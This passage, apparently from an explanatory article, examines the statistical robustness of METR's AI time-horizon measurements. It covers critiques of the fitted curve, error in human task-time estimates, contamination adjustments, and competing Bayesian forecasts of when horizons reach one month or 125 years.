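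Their flexible curve predicted held-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures they used. The improvement is hard to see for most single systems but shows up when the data are pooled. The horizons hardly change for the strongest systems, but they change substantially for six older ones with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so if the flexible curve is right, those intervals missed the true horizons.

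Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability, the single number that sets its chances on every task. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's estimate for an older system, a pseudo-true value, may thus measure the system's ability well while being wrong about which tasks it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that an increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

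### How long the tasks take people

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. Barry estimated the error in these times from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both an estimated and a measured time. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. People have completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

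Errors this large make the estimates biased as well as imprecise. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times are too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's data indicate. This makes the strongest systems look better than they are. When Barry capped all task lengths at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10–15%.

He also used SIMEX, which adds artificial noise to the task lengths, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on this number, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. He couldn't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

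The adjustments can add up. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the Opus 4.6 estimate falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five long machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. With the public tasks removed and the noise adjustment applied, four different curves give between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours. This combination is too harsh as a best guess, because removing valid tasks doesn't correct an error. But an interval around 5 hours would extend well below 5.3 hours.

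Other changes push the estimates up. When a professional fails a task, METR usually ignores the attempt, although a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis from 29 November, counted failed attempts, and horizons rose by 28–47%. Including the random error in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error would matter much more. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than the people it means to represent, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The bootstrap can't detect this because resampling the data doesn't reveal an error that all the data share.

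### Forecasts that fit the same past

Many readers use METR's chart to predict when AI systems will be able to do months or years of work. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, February 2026) reanalysed the data with a Bayesian model from educational testing, which estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. Unlike METR's model, it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

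Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Linear growth corresponds to METR's exponential trend, in which horizons double at regular intervals. Quadratic growth speeds up, power-law growth can speed up or slow down, and saturating growth levels off. All four shapes fit the existing results about equally well. The table gives the dates when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years. Moss links the 125-year threshold to one group's forecast of when AI could automate coding.

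| Shape of growth | One month: mean date (95% credible interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

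Each interval assumes that the curve shape in its row is right. The linear interval for 125 years is a little over two years wide, but a reader who doesn't know which shape is right has to consider everything from mid-2028 to never. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, and the data barely changed his prior belief about when that would be. He writes that his intervals are too narrow even if the row's shape is right, because he treated human task times as known.

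Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the linear shape or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the four models to all the data and found that they were still about equally good. METR and Moss don't disagree much about the saturating curve. METR says on its results page that it doesn't fit one because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early data would give very different ceilings. In his January note, Kwa had warned that in one well-known forecasting model, an assumption about how fast growth accelerates can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

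Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons were too long by about a factor of ten, held up less well. Suppose an AI system solves a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time, but solves the easier half of one-hour tasks 97% of the time and the harder half 35% of the time. Its chance of solving a random one-hour task is then 66%. Moss thought METR's horizons were based on the success rate for a task of average difficulty, when users need the rate for a random task.

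Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it fits the curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length and doesn't calculate an average difficulty. Barry agreed. Moss conceded that his description of METR's approach was wrong, though he doubted that it matched either definition exactly.

The estimates still differ widely. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figure for a random task was about 5 minutes. Barry's own Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would make long tasks look more unpredictable than they are. Moss agreed that this was plausible and wrote that, for now, 80% horizons probably depend mostly on the analyst's prior.

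### The estimates at the end of 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that AI systems had nearly exhausted the enlarged suite. METR added the last point to the old chart in May, for Claude Mythos Preview, and published a new version on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents that update, which adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continue to grow exponentially, while AI systems remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

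Adding longer tasks should reduce the dependence on the curve's shape, because the 50% point for a strong system will again lie among tasks it has attempted. But it increases the dependence on human times, since few people will spend weeks on a test task for METR to time. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for longer tasks, and that a check based on a straight-line model wouldn't reveal a change.

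The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. An error that makes every horizon 30% too long leaves the doubling time unchanged, just as a bias shared by two polls cancels when we compare them. METR's January estimate was a doubling every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161, and Moss's was about 4.3 months. None of the variations of the analysis that ErnestScribbler tried changed the doubling time by 10% or more, even those that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But an error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel. If METR had given the harder tasks to its faster testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without data on individual testers, and has asked METR for it.
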